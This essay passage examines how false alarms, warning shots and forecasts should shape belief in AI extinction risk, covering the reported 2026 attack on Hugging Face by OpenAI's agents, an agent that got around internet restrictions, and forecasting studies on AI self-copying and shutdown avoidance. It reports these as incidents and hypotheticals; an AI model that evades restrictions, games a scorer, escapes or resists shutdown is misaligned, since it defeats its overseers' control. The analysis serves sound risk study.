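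Surveys conflict on whether false tornado alarms make people less likely to protect themselves. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such relation among 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states. Respondents who *believed* that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

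Both surveys found that people's estimates of the local false alarm rate had little relation to the actual rate. This weakens the cry-wolf explanation, because people can hardly be responding to a rate they don't know. They might still become a little less careful after each unnecessary trip to the basement, without ever estimating a rate. Or counties with many false alarms might have more casualties for other reasons, such as having more mobile homes. Forecasters have reason to take the effect on casualties seriously, but the evidence doesn't show that people generally stop heeding warnings after false alarms.

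These findings apply only partly to warnings of human extinction. Obeying a tornado warning takes a family perhaps half an hour, so it is worth doing even if three in four warnings are false. Halting a technology for years is a much greater sacrifice, and people may reasonably demand better evidence before they agree to it. Tornadoes also sometimes arrive, which restores trust in the warnings, but an extinction could not restore trust in this way because no one would survive it.

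It is also much harder to learn from false alarms about a rare event. Suppose one forecaster's warnings come true 25 per cent of the time, another's 1 per cent of the time, and a third's never. The first has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of giving 20 false alarms in a row, so such a run would be strong evidence that a forecaster is less reliable than that. The second has an 82 per cent chance, so the same run favours the view that a forecaster is never right over the view that they are right 1 per cent of the time by only about 1.2 to 1. That difference matters because a warning of extinction with a 1 per cent chance of being right would be extremely important.

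### "Past predictions of doom failed, so this one will"

Some sceptics apply the same reasoning to everyone who has ever predicted a catastrophe. They list failed predictions, such as religious prophecies, forecasts of mass starvation from overpopulation, and the more extreme warnings about Y2K, and conclude that the forecast about AI will fail too.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to this argument in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024). The title refers to a list of old fears about coffee that someone used to mock fears about AI. Alexander mainly objects that people have also worried about things that did happen, and that the sceptic gives no reason to think AI is more like coffee than like those things. If the list is meant only to show that such fears can be mistaken, hardly anyone disagrees.

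A sceptic can answer that the warnings that came true were about wars, epidemics and accidents, and that nobody has ever correctly predicted human extinction. This is a better argument because it compares predictions of extinction only with other predictions of extinction. However, it can't justify much confidence. Suppose someone knows of 50 failed predictions of extinction, has no other information, and begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. The rule that the newcomer at the chemical plant used then gives the next prediction a 1 in 52 chance of coming true, or about 2 per cent. Few people who make this argument would accept an estimate that high.

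The estimate also assumes that the new prediction resembles the old ones. We can learn very little about a forecast based on experiments from a date that a preacher calculated from scripture. The most relevant failures are those of people who used similar methods, such as the scientists who applied the theory of nuclear winter to the fires in Kuwait. Precautions also prevented some predicted disasters, so a list of every one that did not happen would include real dangers, such as the loss of the ozone layer.

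The list of failed forecasts is most useful as a reason to be suspicious of dramatic forecasts in general. Anyone who makes one should be able to explain how their method differs from those that failed, but once they have, the sceptic has to discuss the method.

### When a warning shot leads to action

Three Mile Island changed opinion and regulation, while many worse accidents changed neither. A framework published on the discussion site LessWrong in 2026 lists eight conditions under which an AI disaster would lead to effective action. The last column of the table compares these conditions with Three Mile Island.

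| Condition | What it requires | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible enough to expect | It happened |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent the larger disaster | Most reactors in use today did not exist yet |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Days of dramatic coverage, and a film on the same subject |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough for people to notice a change | The crisis lasted about a week |
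| Unexpected | People had not already allowed for it | The industry had said it couldn't happen |
| Attributed | People blame the right technology | Nobody doubted that a reactor was the cause |
| Backlash | People want less of the technology | Opposition to new plants rose |
| Response ready | Someone has a workable policy to propose | Campaigners and regulators already had proposals |

Three Mile Island meets all eight of the framework's criteria, although it killed nobody. This supports the framework's claim that people's reactions don't depend on harm alone, but the support is limited, because anyone designing such a framework would have had famous accidents like this one in mind. COVID-19, by contrast, caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic.

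The impression a cyberattack leaves on the public can be out of proportion to the damage it does. In 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. Americans do remember the queues for petrol in 2021, when Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, shut down its pipeline after criminals attacked its billing systems but did not damage the pipeline itself.

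An AI disaster could easily fail to meet one of the conditions. If a terrorist used an AI system to design a virus, investigators might never find out that AI was involved. If attacks gradually became more frequent, people might get used to them. The forum essay *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that people who get their news from different sources may no longer agree on what happened. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, almost nobody is working on what to do after such an event, so the last condition may not be met even if the others are.

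If all eight conditions were necessary, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that they all held would be only 17 per cent. That estimate would be too pessimistic for AI. The conditions are probably related, since a sudden event is also more likely to be visceral. A very strong impression might also make up for the lack of a ready policy. The framework is part of an argument for immediately halting the development of more general AI systems rather than waiting for a disaster. The argument's conclusion that there may never be an effective warning shot is plausible, but the list of conditions doesn't show how likely that is.

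### When harm becomes an argument for more AI

Backlash may be the hardest condition to meet, because people can respond to an AI disaster by asking for better AI. The website for If Anyone Builds It describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. In that scenario, AI companies then say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that governments must let them hurry to build systems that can defend against pandemics.

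Anthropic made a similar argument in November 2025, after it discovered attackers using its AI system Claude to break into other organizations' computers. It said companies should keep developing models that criminals can misuse, because defenders need the same abilities. War also encourages further development. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30 per cent, and a country that sees robots destroyed in place of its soldiers will probably want more of them.

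This response is sometimes correct. If an AI system can find a weakness in a bank's software, the bank would want to find it first. Whether more capable systems help defenders more than attackers is a factual question. The answer may differ between computer networks and viruses, because a network's owner can repair a weakness within days, while a vaccine takes months.

However, the argument applies only to misuse, in which people direct AI systems to do harm. It doesn't apply to the forecast that sufficiently capable systems will escape human control, because on that forecast the defensive system is itself dangerous. A terrorist attack could therefore lead a government to reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risk of escape. The attack wouldn't be evidence that the risk of escape is small, but if the public came to think of misuse as *the* danger of AI, escape would get less attention.

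### Whether understanding can spread without a disaster

Some people who fear extinction from AI think the public can be persuaded without a disaster. They argue that most people care about the danger but have not paid attention to it or do not understand it, and that ordinary explanation can correct this. They also think the usual comparisons with past accidents are misleading, because a politician could survive a reactor accident and then respond to the public outcry, but would die with everyone else if an AI system killed all humans. A politician who understood this would have a selfish reason to act early.

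Nuclear weapons are the main historical example cited to show that leaders can understand a new danger from theory alone. Governments did recognize the bomb's power before anyone had exploded one, but they responded by building it. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy only in 1946, after it had destroyed two cities. Understanding a danger therefore doesn't necessarily make leaders cautious. A government that believed an AI system could defeat every rival might decide to build it before its rivals did.

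People have sometimes restricted a technology before it caused a catastrophe. In 1974, although no accident had happened, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined the genes of different species, and participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year. Governments also agreed to protect the ozone layer before any catastrophe, although not before measurable damage. In both cases, however, restraint required far less sacrifice than it would from AI companies, because the biologists were few and had little money at stake, and chemical companies could develop substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons.

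Supporters of this view have a stronger case when they say that a small incident can draw attention without killing many people, as Three Mile Island did. Both positions allow that an event such as the attack on Hugging Face might help. They differ mainly over whether anything less than a disaster will be enough.

### After the summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Several pauses, laws and agreements followed within three months, though some of them had other causes.

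OpenAI's own pauses have the clearest link to AI incidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced in August that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The attack was probably a major reason but may not have been the only one. Earlier that month, OpenAI had said its next model might reach its highest category of danger in cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), and it might have tightened its controls for that reason alone.

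OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an agent that got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press instead connected it with agents that probed American government websites during the summer. On either account, OpenAI paused because its own systems had misbehaved, though nobody had died. This is good evidence that a company may act, at least for a while, without a catastrophe.

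The European Union's changes to its AI rules took effect on 27 July, two weeks after the attack, but the European Commission had proposed them the previous November, so they can't have been a response to it. The changes also postponed obligations for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. New York had settled the terms of its law on advanced AI by April. Someone who counted the AI laws that took effect after the attack would credit it with decisions that politicians had already made.

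The attack clearly caused Senator Josh Hawley's investigation, which he opened in September specifically to examine it. The attack's role is less clear in the Federal Trade Commission's wider investigation of AI companies. The agency confirmed that investigation the same month, but it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

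On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The incidents may well have contributed, since company leaders had been calling for slower development that month. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord is therefore weak evidence that the incidents persuaded the government to restrain AI, since a government that wanted to calm the public without passing a law would have been just as likely to sign it.

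Opinion polls need similar care. Concern about AI was already growing quickly in early 2026, according to people who campaign on the issue. As an invented example, suppose 50 per cent of Americans were worried in January, 55 per cent in June and 60 per cent in September. If the earlier trend had continued, the September figure would have been 58 per cent, so the summer's incidents could explain only 2 points of the rise since June. Two polls of 1,000 people each must differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, by the standard that Rankin and colleagues used.

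A better comparison would use a question that one pollster had asked several times before July and kept asking afterwards. Pollsters should also ask what people want done, because in 1979 many Americans became more worried about new reactors without wanting to close the old ones. Even then, a poll from September 2026 might be too early to show how long the effect will last. In the nine months after Three Mile Island, opinion on nuclear power swung towards opponents, back to supporters, towards opponents again and then partly back. The same interval after the attack on Hugging Face ends in April 2027.

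## Saying in advance what would count as evidence

Polls from before and after the attack on Hugging Face could show whether people changed their minds, but not whether they changed them by the right amount. To judge that, we would need to know how likely each person had thought such an attack was, and few people had written this down. People can fix this by recording their estimates before anything happens.

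### Writing the record

A useful record contains:

1. The forecast, with a date and a probability.
2. The claims inside it about mechanism, frequency, reach and timing.
3. Events in the next few years that would bear on those claims, described so that a stranger could tell whether they had happened. The list should include quiet periods.
4. The probability of each event if the forecast is true, and its probability if the forecast is false.
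5. The name of someone who will decide which events have happened, and a date for doing so.

The two probabilities for each event give its likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate.

Suppose Maya, who works on AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and Leo, a software engineer, puts it at 1 per cent. They agree to watch for AI agents that copy themselves to outside computers without instructions. For the next two years they record the following. (All the numbers are invented.)

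| Next two years | Maya: if catastrophe / if not | Maya's new estimate | Leo: if catastrophe / if not | Leo's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escape | 40% / 70% | 12.5% | 50% / 74% | 0.7% |
| Escape, stopped within a week | 40% / 25% | 29% | 20% / 25% | 0.8% |
| Escape, not stopped within a week | 20% / 5% | 50% | 30% / 1% | 23% |

Two years later, one agent has escaped. It copied itself to a rented server, and the company that owned it shut the copy down after three days. Maya's estimate rises to 29 per cent and Leo's falls to 0.8 per cent.

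Maya and Leo now disagree more, but what they wrote in advance limits what each can claim, and hindsight bias can't change it. Maya can't call the escape proof of a coming catastrophe, because she had put the chance of such an escape at 25 per cent even if no catastrophe was coming. She had also accepted that two quiet years would make her less worried. Leo can take comfort from the containment only because he had agreed that a longer escape would raise his estimate to 23 per cent, so he can't dismiss it as a glitch if the next copy runs for a month.

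The record also shows that this incident was a poor test of who forecasts better, because Maya had given it a 28 per cent chance overall and Leo 25 per cent. Its occurrence therefore favours her by only about 1.1 to 1.

Their numbers may not be sensible, but other people can now see which ones to question. A forum post, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests using someone else's list of events and filling in your own probabilities. Leo could avoid committing himself by giving every event a likelihood ratio close to 1, but then he couldn't cite any of them as evidence later.

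### Twenty-two forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a larger attempt. The researchers organized an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

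All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median initial estimate was 0.10 per cent among sceptics and 25 per cent among concerned participants.

The participants then helped to list events that might happen by 2030. They estimated how likely each event was and what they would think of the risk if that event happened. They had about ten minutes for most events and about an hour for a few. The table gives the median answers for some of the events, so a row does not show any one person's answers.

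| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 30% | 30% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% | 17% | 32% |
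| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |

An AI disaster with more than 10,000 deaths would raise the median sceptic's estimate of existential risk to only 0.25 per cent. This may be reasonable, since it is two and a half times the starting estimate, and someone who expects society to respond well to such a disaster has a reason to think the harm would stop there. The definition of a disaster also includes costly failures in which nobody dies.

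### How informative an event would be

An event that would completely change someone's mind is a poor test if they think it will almost certainly not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore averaged over both answers. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event, the *value of information* of C is

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D is the improvement a forecaster should expect in their score from using the new probability p instead of the old one q, if p is right.

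In one example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35 per cent. If AI does this, her estimate of the risk will rise to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7 per cent. By the formula, finding out which happens is worth about 2 per cent as much to her as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That is about as informative as the concerned group's best questions about events before 2030.

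Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster came to put the risk at 5 per cent or more, and the concerned group if at least three of five named alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) halved their estimates. The median sceptic would learn nothing from the researchers' revisions. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared, but that doesn't specify what the evidence would be.

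The researchers also looked for events that would bring the two sides together. The best was METR's finding on copying, resources and shutdown. For the median pair of participants by this measure, a sceptic at 0.2 per cent and a concerned participant at 22.9 per cent, learning the result would narrow the gap by about 1 percentage point on average, or roughly 5 per cent. Most of that narrowing comes from the case where METR does not find these abilities, because the concerned participant would then drop to 19.4 per cent. If METR did find them, the gap would widen, because the concerned participant would rise to 30.5 per cent while the sceptic barely moved.

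The figure is small for good reasons. By conservation of expected evidence, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1 per cent. The two sides also disagree about timing over several centuries, which news from 2030 can't settle. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two sides gave fairly similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent, to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

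### Conditional trees

Better questions might close more of the gap. To find some, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters. Each person named an event that they thought at least 10 per cent likely and that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction. They could then suppose that the event had happened and name a later one, producing a tree of events up to 2070. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each would change their estimate of the risk.

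They compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than every popular question. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is fair support for the method, but only eight people rated the questions, and the websites had not chosen theirs to be informative about extinction.

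The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths *and* society would respond ineffectually. It was 6.3 per cent as informative as a definite answer about existential risk would be, compared with 0.3 per cent for the best popular question. It covers the response as well as the deaths, so it tests how far such a disaster might go and not only whether one can start. Another good question covered harms without any deaths, such as AI systems preventing at least 5 per cent of a country's adults from voting in a national election. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone record forecasts on four of the most informative questions.

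### Which of the events have happened

Most of the 2023 questions stay open until 2030, but some already seem to fit events of 2026. One was whether an AI system that had cost at least $10 million would seek power in some way, such as by hacking autonomously, and developers would then try to disable it. The attack on Hugging Face may count, because OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved. The company may have had other reasons, but the question requires only that the shutdown come after the behaviour.

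If the attack counts, the 2023 forecasts imply that the median sceptic should now put the risk at about 0.20 per cent and the median concerned participant at about 30 per cent. Both would be more worried, and the gap between them would have grown from about 25 percentage points to about 30.

The attack does not meet the condition about copying, resources and shutdown, because the agents did not avoid being stopped. It also does not answer a question about sustained deception of human experts, because the agents were apparently trying to fool a scorer rather than people.

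The mathematical question may be closer to an answer. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the listed problems. The following month it released 722 manuscripts by the same model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If experts accept the claimed result as a full solution, it will still be the kind of result the participants expected to learn little from.

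We can work out what the 2023 participants should think now, but we don't know whether they think it. Cotra's remark about a takeover did not include a revised probability. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. Asking the 22 participants from 2023 about Hugging Face would give an earlier answer.

### Whether people change their estimates at all

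In 2023, eight weeks of argument between sceptics and concerned participants changed their estimates of the risk little. The median sceptic ended at 0.12 per cent and the median concerned participant at 20 per cent. Participants could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Events outside the project influenced these three more than the arguments within it, and none of those events was a disaster.

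A talk had a larger effect on a different audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at Harvard University before and after Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and took questions. The median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent among the 89 people who answered both surveys, about half the audience.

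The shift in the median overstates the change, because people chose between seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject became more worried, and none became less worried. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two became less worried and none became more worried.

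The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with that title, and they answered on the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is one of the survey's two authors. The survey is good evidence that an argument can change newcomers' views within an evening, but nobody asked them again later to see whether the change lasted.

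The Forecasting Research Institute also repeatedly surveys a panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI better than nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. People who agree about the arrival of such AI may still disagree about its danger. In 2023 both sides gave powerful AI about a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe differed by a factor of 250.

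The panel answered in April and May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, so its answers could be compared with answers given afterward. The comparison also depends on how the questions are worded. In a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, a reader objects that one question asks what share of the panel will later choose a "slow" scenario. Someone who answers 30 per cent is predicting a vote, so the institute can't tell how likely they think the scenario is.

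### Problems with recording evidence in advance

Real events seldom match the descriptions people write in advance. Suppose investigators learn that an engineer had told the agent in Maya and Leo's example to "back everything up". Maya will say that the escape still counts, and Leo will say that the agent was following instructions. Their record of what would count doesn't settle this, but it narrows the argument to that instruction. A participant in the 2023 project complained that the answers to one question depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

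People may also imagine different events when they read the same words. Asked whether AI will resist being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic pictures a technicality. They could give very different answers and still agree about any particular incident.

Forecasters may not know how they would react, either. The 2023 participants considered two AI disasters within three years, the second about ten times as large as the first. After ten minutes of thought, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk following such disasters was 37 per cent. After an hour, it was 17 per cent, lower than their original estimate. One person said 90 per cent and another 6. The estimate could reasonably rise or fall, since such disasters could mean that AI is out of control or could frighten governments into controlling it. But an answer that reverses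 after 50 more minutes of thought is a weak commitment. Many concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little, although attention from policymakers did change some of those estimates during the project.

The most serious objection is that the event someone is waiting for may come too late. Suppose Leo would support strict limits on AI only if his estimate reached 5 per cent. Only an escape lasting more than a week would raise it that far, and by his own figures the chance of one in the next two years is about 1.3 per cent. He has therefore almost decided against limits already, and if such an escape did happen, it might be impossible to end.

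A record can reduce this problem if it includes milder and earlier events, such as a test in which an agent tries to break out of a sealed copy of a company's network. Officials could agree beforehand which test result would oblige them to act, perhaps without first agreeing on the probability of extinction. One participant in the 2023 project thought that a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity were both "too damn high", and so called for the same policies.
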